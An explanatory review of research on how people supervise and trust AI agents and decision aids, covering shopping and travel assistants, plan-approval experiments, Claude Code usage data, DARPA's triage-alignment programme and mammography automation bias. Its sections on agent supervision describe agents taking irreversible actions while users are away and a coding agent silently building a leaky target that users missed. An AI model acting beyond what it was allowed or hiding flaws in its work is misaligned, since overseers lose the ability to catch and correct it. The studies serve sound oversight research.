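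- What the assistant told them. Half the participants saw only short statements of each recommendation or action. The other half also saw a preview of what the assistant would do and a brief reason, such as the price or the delivery time.

Each participant used both versions of the assistant, in a balanced order, but saw only one kind of message. The assistant that acted went ahead either way, so the preview was not a request for permission.

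People finished about 26 seconds sooner when the assistant acted, taking roughly 150 seconds instead of 180. They also felt more uneasy, by about 0.75 points on a five-point scale among those who received minimal messages. The preview reduced unease by a similar amount in both versions.

The effects on trust and perceived control depended on the messages. The table shows differences in points on the five-point scales, calculated from the paper's fitted model, with the recommending assistant and minimal messages as the starting point:

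| | Minimal messages | Preview and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, assistant recommends | 0 | +0.55 |
| Trust, assistant acts | −0.35 | +1.17 |
| Perceived control, assistant recommends | 0 | +0.09 |
| Perceived control, assistant acts | −0.61 | +0.19 |

Letting the assistant act lowered trust and perceived control only when its messages were minimal, though the paper's abstract reports the drop without that condition. People who saw previews trusted the assistant about 0.6 points more when it acted than when it only recommended, and felt about equally in control either way. The effect of letting the assistant act depended on message type for both trust and control (*p* < 0.001 for both interactions). It makes sense that people value a preview more when the assistant is about to act than when they will do the clicking themselves.

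The paper reports an average perceived transparency of 5.18 for the preview group on a scale that ends at 5, so at least one reported number is wrong. The preview always came with a reason, so the experiment can't show which of the two made the difference.

The odds that a participant reversed at least one of the assistant's choices were about three times as high when it acted (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 6.9). The preview made no measurable difference to these overrides. Part of the increase may come from the researchers counting an override only when a participant undid something, such as by taking a product out of the cart or changing the delivery option. Someone who dislikes a recommendation can click on something else and have little to undo, but if the assistant has already put the product in the cart, they have to remove it, which counts as an override.

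A bigger limitation is that the researchers did not vary whether the assistant was right. A participant who changed the delivery option may have caught a mistake or preferred to wait and pay less. The experiment shows how often people intervened, but not whether they relied on the assistant appropriately.

### What a preview does to checking

The researchers also tracked where participants looked. Those who saw previews spent about 5 percentage points more of their time looking at the chat when the assistant made recommendations, and the difference was larger when it acted. This is unsurprising, since their chat contained more text.

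Two other measures are more informative about checking. After the assistant acted, people with previews looked at the updated cart or controls about a third of a second sooner, but moved their gaze between the chat and the controls about 30% less often than people with minimal messages. The researchers interpret this as more efficient checking. Someone who knows what should be in the cart can check it without going back to the chat. But less careful checking could produce the same pattern, and telling the two apart would require a wrong product in the cart. People can look at something without taking it in, as the students in the space capsule experiments did, so a quick look at the cart is poor evidence that someone noticed what was in it.

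*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports an experiment that measured how accurately people used an aid. Participants managed missions of uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. Everyone worked with both a low-transparency and a high-transparency version of the aid. Some participants also received feedback on their trust. If their trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully.

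Higher transparency led people to use the advice more accurately. It also improved decision times, workload and ratings of trust and usability. The feedback did not improve accuracy or add to the benefit of transparency, probably because people were told to check harder but were given nothing new to check. The aid only gave advice, however, so the benefit of transparency may not carry over to an agent that acts before the person has finished reading.

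### Asking for permission

In the shopping experiment, the assistant that acted both did more of the work and needed no approval. *Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026) kept the work the same and varied only whether the assistant needed approval.

Employed adults in Germany played an employee who needed to request a business trip through a chatbot. One version of the chatbot filed the request as soon as it had enough information. The other listed the details and filed the request only after the participant confirmed them. Each participant used one version, then rated its transparency, ease of use and usefulness, how much they trusted it, and how much control they felt they had (perceived autonomy). The abstract lists 451 participants, but the results cover 462.

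None of the five ratings differed significantly between the two versions on its own. Hennekeuser and colleagues report a barely significant difference when they test all five together (*p* = 0.047), and the version accounted for about 2.4% of the variation in the combination of ratings that best separated the groups. They cite a second test as confirmation, but it covered the version, age and gender together, so age and gender could have produced its result. An experiment of this size had a good chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation in a single rating, so if asking for permission changes trust or perceived autonomy in a task like this, the change is probably small.

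Younger people rated the chatbot as more transparent and more useful than older people did, whichever version they used. The experiment found no evidence that age changed the effect of asking first. In their discussion, Hennekeuser and colleagues write that age also affected perceived autonomy and ease of use, but their tables contradict this. They suggest that a chatbot could infer a user's age and adjust how often it asks for confirmation. Their results give no reason to do so, although an experiment with 462 people could clearly detect only a fairly large interaction between age and asking first.

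Three differences between the experiments might explain why permission seemed to matter less here than in the shopping experiment. The shoppers used both versions within a few minutes and could compare them, while each traveller saw only one. The travellers were also assigned a destination and date, so they had little reason to object to what the chatbot filed. Finally, the questions about transparency differed. The shoppers said whether they understood what the assistant did and why, while the travellers said whether they understood how the chatbot's algorithm produced its answers, which a request for confirmation doesn't explain.

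### Approving a plan that contains a mistake

Neither of these experiments tested whether asking first helps people catch errors. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an agent that often made errors. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a weak language model by current standards, and worked in a simulation. It wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out step by step. Three of the six plans were flawed. Participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and every correct result.

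The experiment had four groups. In one, the agent planned and acted alone. In the second, participants could edit the plan before the agent carried it out. In the third, the agent proposed each action and waited, and participants could approve it, send feedback or specify a different action. The fourth group did both. The table gives the share of participants who ended up with the correct result in three of the tasks, and the average over all six:

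| Task | Agent alone | Person edits plan | Person approves actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (the plan merged two transactions into one step) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set an alarm (the plan was correct) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

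Involving people helped when they could correct a mistake where it arose. Editing the plan repaired some of the currency exchanges, and approving actions rescued some of the trips. But most people given the chance to correct these mistakes missed them. Participants also sometimes spoiled a correct plan by editing it, as they did in the alarm task. Over the six tasks, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

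Of the 124 participants who approved actions, 114 changed at least one. In the shopping experiment, people also often stepped in when the assistant acted. He and colleagues' results show that people can intervene often and still correct the wrong things, so frequent intervention is not evidence of good oversight.

Taking part in the planning did not improve trust calibration either. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, and He and colleagues counted trusting a good plan or distrusting a flawed one as calibrated. The average was about 50% in all four groups. Someone who trusted all six of the agent's original plans would have scored 50%. A flawed plan can look sensible, and on the three tasks where the agent produced one, between 3% and 27% of each group gave a calibrated answer.

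Taking part in both stages also increased participants' workload. People with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more, but their trust in its results was slightly less well calibrated (*r* = −0.20). This correlation does not show that the experience made their calibration worse, because people differ in many other ways.

### How people supervise coding agents

In the experiments so far, researchers randomly chose which participants would approve actions or see a preview. Companies that sell agents have a different kind of evidence, records of what their customers choose to do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published figures from such records for Claude Code, a coding agent that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer.

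A February 2026 Anthropic study examined how users' supervision of an AI agent changes with experience. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Among people who had used the agent for at least 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki. The same summary reports that interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

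These two trends are compatible. People who approve every action have little need to interrupt the agent because they can refuse its next action, while people who let it run have to step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users seem to be moving from approving each action (being "in the loop") to supervising the agent and intervening when necessary (being "on the loop").

The data can't show that experience teaches people to supervise better. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted in The Greek Courier, notes that Claude Code requires approval for each action by default. Part of the rise may therefore come from people who always wanted the agent to act more independently and eventually changed the setting. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group of experienced users. A larger sample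 would not solve either problem. A later Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, far more than any experiment, but these people still chose for themselves how to use the agent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the agent would stop asking about every action by default on several subscription plans. It reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. That is plausible, but the approval rate alone doesn't establish it. If an agent asks to take 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, a user who refuses any 30 has a 97% approval rate. Those 30 could include all 20 harmful actions, which would make the user an excellent supervisor who was wrong only 10 times, or just one, which would make the review almost worthless.

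The announcement also says that customers who use the new mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of changes that programmers submit to a shared project). But more productive programmers may be more likely to choose the mode. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer. A randomized comparison would have to assign programmers to approve actions or not, and plant some harmful actions for them to find.

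### Finished work that its owner doesn't understand

In most of these sessions, the agent works only briefly before control returns to the user. In Anthropic's February study, the median turn lasted 45 seconds, though the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied a task long enough for an early mistake to spoil everything after it.

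Twenty professionals at a technology company thought aloud while they worked with a coding agent for 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a firm. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to find a reasonable substitute. Left to itself, the agent tended to invent one from the same information it then used to make the predictions. It might, for example, label everyone who sends few emails as having left, then use the number of emails to predict who left. Such a model appears to be over 90% accurate but does not predict who actually leaves.

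Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of these models contained this flaw. None of the 11 people who produced them noticed it. Four of the 11 were experts in data science, based on their own ratings of their skills and experience.

Participants who left more of the decisions to the agent finished more of the task but could explain less of what they had made. Involvement correlated with understanding at 0.73 and with completeness at −0.59. On questions about their own work, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of these three handed the work to several agents at once and ran out of time before he could review the result.

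People who trusted the agent more were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. Novices were also less involved than they had said they usually are, by about one step on a five-step scale. That comparison is a little unfair to them, because this task was unfamiliar.

Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses to test. They did not assign anyone to delegate more or less, so people who understood data science may have stayed involved because they had something to contribute. The 30-minute limit also forced participants to choose between finishing and understanding, a choice that people with a whole day might not face. Ma and colleagues write in the abstract that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but delegation correlated significantly with completeness and understanding, not with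 validity.

### What an undo button leaves out

An experiment with a mock shopping cart can show only a limited amount about how people will supervise agents that work for hours. *When Interfaces “Act for You”* limits its conclusions to short, low-stakes tasks whose results people can see at once and reverse.

When an action is easy to reverse, asking first and going ahead differ little. If the assistant adds the wrong shoes to the cart, the shopper can take them out as easily as she could have refused them. But if an agent emails a customer or deletes the only copy of a file, nobody can usefully undo it. The 26 seconds that the shoppers saved could be well worth the risk of a mistake in the first case but nowhere near worth it in the second. Even reversible actions become hard to undo once the agent has built on them. Someone who discovers after three hours that the agent misread the data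 in the first ten minutes may have to throw away nearly everything it has done since.

Mistakes are also harder to find when an agent takes many actions. If one action in 500 is a serious mistake, a shopping task with four actions would contain one only about once in 125 tasks, so participants would rarely see one unless the experimenters planted it. An agent that takes 1,000 actions in an afternoon would make two on average, and its supervisor would have to find them among 998 harmless actions. The shopping sessions lasted 10 to 12 minutes, which is too short to show whether people keep reading previews after the first few hundred.

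A supervisor's position can also change during a long task without anyone deciding it should. If a programmer starts an agent and goes to lunch, she is still on the loop according to the software's settings, but she is off the loop in practice if the agent does something irreversible while she is away. This cannot happen in an experiment that keeps participants in front of a screen for the whole session.

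A better test would run for several hours and assign people at random to approve every action, review the work at fixed points, or interrupt when they see fit. The experimenters would plant a few mistakes, make some impossible to reverse within the simulation, and let participants do other work while the agent runs. They could then measure how many mistakes each group caught, how much harm the agent did before they caught them, and how much good work they rejected.

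## Battlefield triage: an AI that decides as the medic would

Experimenters can plant a mistake only if they know what the right action would have been. In triage, the ranking of wounded people for treatment, they sometimes don't. Suppose a combat medic reaches a gunman and the man he has just shot. Both are bleeding heavily, and she can treat only one at a time. One experienced medic might start with the victim because he did nothing wrong, while another might start with whoever is closer because she thinks medics shouldn't consider guilt. Neither would be making a medical error, so nobody can mark an AI's choice between the two men right or wrong.

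The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up the In the Moment programme to study decisions of this kind. *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), DARPA's announcement of the programme, describes them as decisions made under uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values, where trusted people disagree and no right answer exists. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, said that the usual ways of evaluating AI fail here because they require people to agree on the right outcome first.

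Turek's team borrowed an idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers compare the boundary an algorithm draws with the spread of boundaries that experts draw. If the algorithm's boundaries fall within that spread over many trials, the researchers count it as comparable to a human. In the case of the gunman, if six of ten medics would treat the victim first and four would treat the gunman first, an AI could make either choice and stay within the spread.

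That standard would not satisfy a medic who feels strongly about the gunman, so the programme also studies whether an AI can decide as a particular person would. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives the hypothesis that people will be more willing to trust an AI with difficult decisions if it can be aligned to them personally. The programme treats delegating decisions to the AI as the sign of that trust.

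### Turning priorities into a target

To align an AI to a medic, researchers first have to measure what she cares about. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a slide presentation led by the head of the programme's evaluation team, used four attributes:

- Merit focus is how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
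- Affiliation focus is how far she ranks them by their closeness to her own military unit.
- Personal safety is how much weight she gives to her own safety when there is danger.
- Search or stay is how far she prefers to look for more casualties over treating the ones she has found.

Researchers estimate these attributes from a medic's choices in short written scenarios that each set one consideration against another. Hu, Ray and colleagues published an earlier set of triage scenarios in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). That set used six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and utilitarianism. Merit focus resembles moral desert, another of the six.

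The next step is to make an AI choose as the medic would. Kitware, a software company that built some of the programme's AI decision-makers, explains its method in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple formula then selects the option whose ratings are closest to the target.

Suppose merit focus runs from 0 to 1 and the medic's answers put her at 0.8. The language model rates "treat the victim first" at 0.9 and "treat the gunman first" at 0.2. The first option is 0.1 away from her score and the second is 0.6 away, so the AI chooses to treat the victim first. For a colleague whose merit focus is 0.3, the distances are 0.6 and 0.1, so the same AI chooses to treat the gunman first.

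Different attributes can favor different patients. Suppose the gunman belongs to the medic's own unit, the victim does not, and the medic's affiliation focus is 0.9. The model rates treating the victim at 0.1 for affiliation and treating the gunman at 0.9. If the formula adds up the distances, the victim's total distance from her target is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and the gunman's is 0.6 + 0 = 0.6, so the AI treats the gunman. An AI that used only her merit focus would have treated the victim.

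*ALIGN* (2025), a paper on software for comparing such decision-makers, gives an example in which a thief is more seriously injured than the person who tried to stop him. The baseline AI, which had no target, treated the thief first because of his injuries. The AI with a high target for moral desert treated the other person first despite his lesser injuries, citing his greater "moral merit".

### Scoring the match

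An alignment score is a computed match between a person's decisions and the AI's. The simplest version gives 1 if both make the same choice and 0 if they don't. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, used a more elaborate one because people do not express a priority equally strongly in every situation. They represented each attribute as a probability distribution and compared the medic's distribution with the AI's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

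JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q* ‖ *M*)

*P* is the person's distribution, *Q* is the AI's, *M* is the average of the two, and *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a medic puts the victim first in 80% of cases, the result is about 0.01 for an AI that does so in 70% of cases and about 0.28 for one that does so in 20%.

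This score compares overall patterns, so it can miss disagreements about individual patients. If a medic and an AI judge the same ten cases and each favours the victim in five, their divergence is 0 even if they chose a different five and so disagreed on all ten.

Cohn and colleagues' preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 scenarios per person. They used fewer and estimated a smooth distribution from the answers. Smoothing makes profiles easier to compare but adds no information about the person, so some of the apparent mismatch between a medic and an AI may come from error in measuring the medic.

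### What the military medics chose

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and analysed data from 64 of them. Most of the 75 were combat medics, and the others included nurses, paramedics and physician assistants.

The experiment had four steps:

1. Each participant worked through the scenarios that measured the attributes.
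2. The researchers chose two targets for the AI, the one most like the participant and the one least like them.
3. The participant saw decisions by an AI steered to the similar target (aligned), an AI steered to the dissimilar one (misaligned) and an AI with no target (baseline).
4. The participant rated how much they trusted each decision-maker, and chose between pairs of them as the one to delegate to.

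The researchers then tested whether the alignment score predicted the ratings and the choices:

| Outcome | Association with alignment | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, AI aligned on one attribute | *r* = 0.22, *p* = 0.002 | 189, from 63 people |
| Trust, AI aligned on several attributes | *r* = 0.23, *p* < 0.001 | 256, from 64 people |
| Preference for delegating to the aligned AI over the baseline | Odds ratio 2.75, *p* < 0.001 | 256 |

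The medics trusted an AI more when its decisions resembled theirs, but the relationship is weak. A correlation of 0.22 or 0.23 means that alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers picked the most and least similar AIs, which should have made the relationship look stronger than it would among AIs chosen at random. Most of the variation must therefore have come from something else, such as how much each medic trusts AI in general or inconsistency in the ratings.

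For each additional unit of alignment, the odds of preferring the aligned AI were 2.75 times as high. A medic with an even chance of preferring it at one alignment score would have about a 73% chance at a score one unit higher. McVay and colleagues do not define the unit, so the ratio does not show how much closer an AI would have to come to a medic's priorities for the medic to prefer it.

Participants who were willing to delegate chose the aligned AI over the baseline in 85% of forced choices. According to Kitware, the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, aims to raise this preference from 60% to 85%. The result excludes participants who were unwilling to delegate, and McVay and colleagues do not report how many there were. If 40 of the 64 had been willing, for example, 85% of their choices would be only 53% of everyone's. A forced choice between two AIs also shows only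 which one a medic prefers, and she might not want to let either make the decision.

A journal article, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), states the same relationship in its title.

McVay and colleagues also checked whether answers to written scenarios predict behaviour. They put participants in a virtual-reality disaster where they could move around freely, and report that the attribute scores predicted the order in which participants treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they reacted to a threat. The slides give no effect sizes, but the check is worthwhile because an AI aligned to a medic's written answers would be of little use if she acted differently under fire.

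### A pilot with civilians

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, ran a simpler experiment for the same programme. They recruited 263 civilians with no medical training, 218 through Reddit and 45 through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants made four triage decisions and then reviewed a simulated decision-maker's choices in four similar scenarios, each paired with one of the first four. For example, if the first scenario in a pair involved a child who would have a better quality of life after treatment, the second did too, but the child was of the other sex and had a different injury. The alignment score was 1 if the participant and the decision-maker made corresponding choices and 0 if they made opposite ones.

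The researchers also randomly assigned participants to one of three versions. One showed an explanation for each choice, another showed it only if the participant pressed a button, and the third gave no explanation.

Alignment correlated with trust at 0.15 in the Reddit sample and 0.22 in the other. These figures are close to the medics', although the two experiments scored alignment differently. In a regression model, matching choices raised the odds of a higher trust rating by a factor of 1.87 (*p* = 0.02). Having no explanation multiplied those odds by 0.64 (*p* = 0.10), but the 95% confidence interval was about 0.38 to 1.08, so the true effect could be a large reduction in trust or none.

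Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the AI, so that an explanation reinforces trust but does not create it. Their own model gives no support for this. Neither interaction between explanations and alignment was significant (*p* = 0.89 and 0.36). The table shows the odds of a higher trust rating that the model implies for each combination. The starting point is a hidden explanation and a choice opposite to the participant's own:

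| | Opposite choice | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation behind a button | 1 | 1.87 |
| Explanation displayed | 0.94 | 1.86 |
| No explanation | 0.64 | 1.68 |

If anything, the estimates point the other way. Omitting the explanation lowered the odds by about 32% when the AI disagreed with the participant but by only about 10% when it agreed. That would make sense, since people need a reason more when they would have decided differently. But the estimates are too imprecise to establish this pattern either.

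They are imprecise partly because 263 people are too few to test an interaction well when even the main effect of having no explanation was uncertain. The group with the button probably also included people who never pressed it, which would make a difference between the groups even harder to detect.

### A match that people may not notice

A person can perceive more or less alignment with an AI than the programme computes. Smith and colleagues changed the details of each scenario to keep participants from immediately recognising it, so some may have received a perfect alignment score without noticing any resemblance. A medic could also feel that an AI thinks like her because it explains itself in phrases she would use, although it chooses different patients.

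Smith and colleagues' introduction defines alignment as something users perceive, but their alignment score records only whether the choices matched. Their trust survey also included statements about whether the decision-maker shared the participant's approach to decisions. If those answers counted towards the trust rating, part of the correlation between alignment and trust shows only that people could tell when the AI had agreed with them.

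Researchers can fix this by asking separately, after each set of decisions, "Does this decision-maker choose as you would?" and "Would you trust it?" They could then see whether computed alignment raises trust only among people who notice it. If it also raises trust among people who don't, medics may find the aligned AI's choices sensible without recognising their own priorities in them.

A master's thesis shows that a researcher and a participant can have very different ideas of alignment. Lee (2024), in *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, asked 132 people to imagine running a clinic that could treat 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had points for profit, relationship with the clinic and severity of their condition. Participants had to collect as many points as possible while keeping the relationship total at least 10 points above the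 profit total. For every point short of that gap, the clinic would lose 10% of its clients.

After choosing, each participant saw the totals a fictional partner had achieved and could keep their own selection or switch to the partner's. Lee varied whether the partner was human or automated, and whether it had met the 10-point rule. Of the 66 people whose partner had met the rule, 39 switched, compared with none of the 66 whose partner had broken it.

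Lee interprets this as a powerful effect of shared goals, but the partner with the wrong goals also gave a bad answer. Accepting that partner's selection would have made the clinic lose clients, so anyone who understood the rules had reason to refuse it, whatever they thought of the partner's priorities. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of alignment from that of correctness, and In the Moment depends on that distinction.

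The "aligned" partner pursued the goals in the instructions, but 42 of the 132 participants adopted their own goals. Of those 42, 38 gave priority to the sickest patients, and several explained that severity should always come first in health care. For them, the partner with the highest alignment by Lee's definition had the wrong priorities, which may be one reason 27 people turned it down.

### Does it matter that the partner is a machine?

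Lee found no significant difference between human and automated partners (*p* = 0.15), although 24 people delegated to a human and 15 to a machine. Lee tested whether the 39 delegators split evenly between the two, which left out the people who had refused. A more informative comparison includes everyone with a rule-abiding partner. If Lee divided them equally between the two kinds of partner, 24 of 33 people (73%) delegated to the human and 15 of 33 (45%) to the machine. A standard chi-squared test of that difference gives a *p*-value of about 0.02.

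This is a reanalysis of one small study, so it is only weak evidence that people prefer a human partner who has reached the same totals. Lee's interviews suggest possible reasons. Some participants delegated to the human to spare their partner's feelings or help their career, and many expected they could have discussed the choice with a person but not with a machine.

In October 2025, British and American researchers ran a trial at two military sites in England that removed such considerations by concealing the AI from participants. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the British defence ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes the work. The researchers measured participants' priorities first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. They looked at merit and affiliation, as in the American experiment, and also at how much weight people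 gave to the number of lives saved and to patients' expected quality of life.

An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or clashed with them. Participants reviewed its decisions and said whether they would trust this "medic" enough to delegate decisions to it. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

Dstl published its account in March 2026 without results, and Craig Langford reported in the *UK Defence Journal* that the analysis was still under way. The two agencies do not appear to have published any findings since.

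Concealing the AI isolates the effect of shared priorities, because participants judge the decisions without knowing what made them. But an army could not field such a system without telling its medics, and knowing might change their answers in either direction. Smith and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and a 2022 paper by Cindy Candrian and Anne Scherer in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person. Even if the British results show a strong preference for the aligned "medic", another experiment would have to test whether participants still prefer it when they know it is an AI.

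### Should trust follow similarity?

If medics trust an AI more the more it decides as they would, their trust could be well calibrated, or they could just be favoring their own judgment. Researchers can't determine which using the usual measures of reliance unless there is a correct answer to compare decisions against.

There is a good argument that such trust is calibrated. If the medic's goal is to treat victims before attackers, an AI with the same priority is more likely to help her achieve it. By Lee and See's definition, that is a good reason to trust it more. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* found that people favour AI verdicts that match their beliefs. Its discussion adds that favouring a source that agrees with you is not necessarily a bias, since it can be a rational way to process information.

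The argument covers only the part of triage that depends on priorities. Even the hardest triage decision rests on facts, such as which of two men will bleed to death first, and an AI can be plainly wrong about them. Sharing a medic's priorities is no evidence that an AI can recognise internal bleeding. If a medic trusts an AI's diagnoses more because its priorities for gunmen match hers, she is overtrusting it.

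*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a rational person who delegates to an AI should balance its values against its accuracy and the range of actions open to it. She would need near-perfect alignment and complete confidence in the AI's knowledge to hand it every possible problem, but for one kind of problem she might reasonably accept an AI with quite different values if it is accurate enough.

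Suppose that 90 of 100 triage decisions depend only on medical facts and 10 on priorities. One AI shares the medic's priorities completely but gets the facts right only 70% of the time, so it decides as she would want in 73 cases (63 + 10). Another gets the facts right 90% of the time but always has the opposite priorities, so it decides as she would want in 81 cases, and she should delegate to it. If 50 of the 100 decisions depended on priorities, the first AI would decide as she would want in 85 cases and the second in only 45. The first AI becomes the better choice once more than about 17 of the 100 decisions depend on priorities. An experiment made up entirely of moral dilemmas can't show whether a medic's own work is above or below that number, and it may lead her to give similarity more weight than it deserves in ordinary triage.

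A medic's priorities can also be wrong by an external standard. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment among wounded soldiers. Medics can still disagree about whom to treat first when injuries are comparable. But a medic with a strong affiliation focus might treat a comrade's broken arm before an enemy's severed artery, and an AI aligned to her might do the same. The enemy soldier would die, even though her trust in the AI would be well founded by Lee and See's definition.

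*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* argues that AI should meet a minimum standard of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness before anyone adjusts it to particular values. This approach suits triage well. Developers could let the target break a tie between comparable patients but prevent it from overriding a large difference in medical need, as it did in the case of the thief.

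### The case for delegation as the test

DARPA still has good reasons to measure delegation. These decisions have no correct answers to count, so the judgement of people who do the work is the best standard available. The 2022 plan was to show triage professionals the decisions of an aligned AI, a baseline AI and a human without revealing which was which, and ask whom they would delegate to. This blinding prevents them from favouring the human out of loyalty or the AI because it seems modern.

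Delegation also matches the intended use better than advice-taking does. Kitware describes the second phase as research on AI that works with the human off the loop, and Smith and colleagues argue that some battlefield decisions must be made within seconds, too fast for anyone to approve them. A medic in that position can't judge each recommendation separately, so she has to decide beforehand whether to hand over a whole class of decisions, based on what she knows of how the AI tends to choose.

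However, delegation in these experiments was hypothetical. The medics read some decisions in a quiet room and said whom they would delegate to, without giving anything up. Their stated preferences between two AIs are therefore closer to questionnaire answers than to decisions to hand over a patient. In Dietvorst's and Zhang's experiments, by contrast, participants who delegated to a worse forecaster lost money.

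A more basic problem is that medics' willingness to delegate to an AI doesn't show whether they should. If researchers call an AI trustworthy because medics delegate to it, they can't detect overreliance, however often the medics are mistaken. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people tend to trust AI too much in grave decisions, and that an AI aligned with human welfare will sometimes need to counter this. An AI designed to win more delegation is meant to increase that trust.

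Researchers could keep the dilemmas and add medical facts that have right answers. They would build four decision-makers, two that share the medic's priorities and two that don't, and make one of each pair miss signs such as a collapsing lung. If medics delegated less often to a decision-maker that shared their priorities when it missed those signs, their trust would depend on competence as well as similarity. If they delegated just as often, they would be overlooking mistakes they are trained to catch because the decision-maker shared their priorities.

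## Medical diagnosis: does experience protect against wrong advice?

Unlike the triage dilemmas, most diagnoses have a right answer that a laboratory test or a panel of specialists can establish, so researchers can give doctors advice they know to be wrong and see who rejects it. Experiments on diagnosis also often include both trainees and senior doctors, which makes it possible to test whether expertise protects people. The nuclear simulator experiment could not test this because no novices took part. The best-known experiment on diagnosis seems to show that experience helps a lot.

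### Fifty mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. Category 2 means a benign finding, and category 5 means cancer is very likely. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI.

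The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the aid's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, as Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category:

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
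| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. Experience seems to have reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but how much is uncertain because the groups averaged only nine people.

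The radiologists also rejected many correct suggestions. The aid was right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms. If the percentages for correct suggestions hold for those 28, an inexperienced radiologist overrode a correct suggestion about 5.7 times and got the right answer despite a wrong one about 2.4 times. That gives about 25 correct ratings out of 40, compared with 28 for copying the aid every time. By the same estimate, the very experienced radiologists got about 28.5 right, roughly the same as the aid, which was wrong 30% of the time.

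### What a simulated aid can show

Dratsch and colleagues controlled the suggestions, so they could observe each person respond to wrong advice 12 times, compared with once in the first space capsule experiment.

The percentages compare accuracy after correct suggestions with accuracy after wrong ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done alone. If an inexperienced radiologist gets 50% right unaided, correct suggestions added about 30 points and wrong ones took away about 30. If she gets 70% right unaided, correct suggestions added only about 10 points and wrong ones took away about 50. Some radiologists who chose a wrong category may also not have been following the aid, since BI-RADS has several categories and a person can reject a wrong suggestion but still choose another wrong answer.

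The ten correct suggestions make the overreliance easier to understand. Someone who starts with no opinion of an aid and sees it get ten out of ten right could reasonably expect it to be right about 92% of the time. (Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, giving 11/12.) The aid's accuracy then dropped to 70%. Radiologists who noticed the drop had good reason to trust the aid less, but they had to detect its errors from the images, which is harder for beginners.

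The high error rate also makes the experiment a poor guide to how much harm a real aid would do. In MASAI, a trial that Sánchez describes, the Swedish screening programme randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without support from a real AI. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and the reading workload was 44% lower. The rate of cancers that were found between screenings was no worse. The two results are compatible, because an aid that badly misleads radiologists when it errs can still help overall if it rarely errs.

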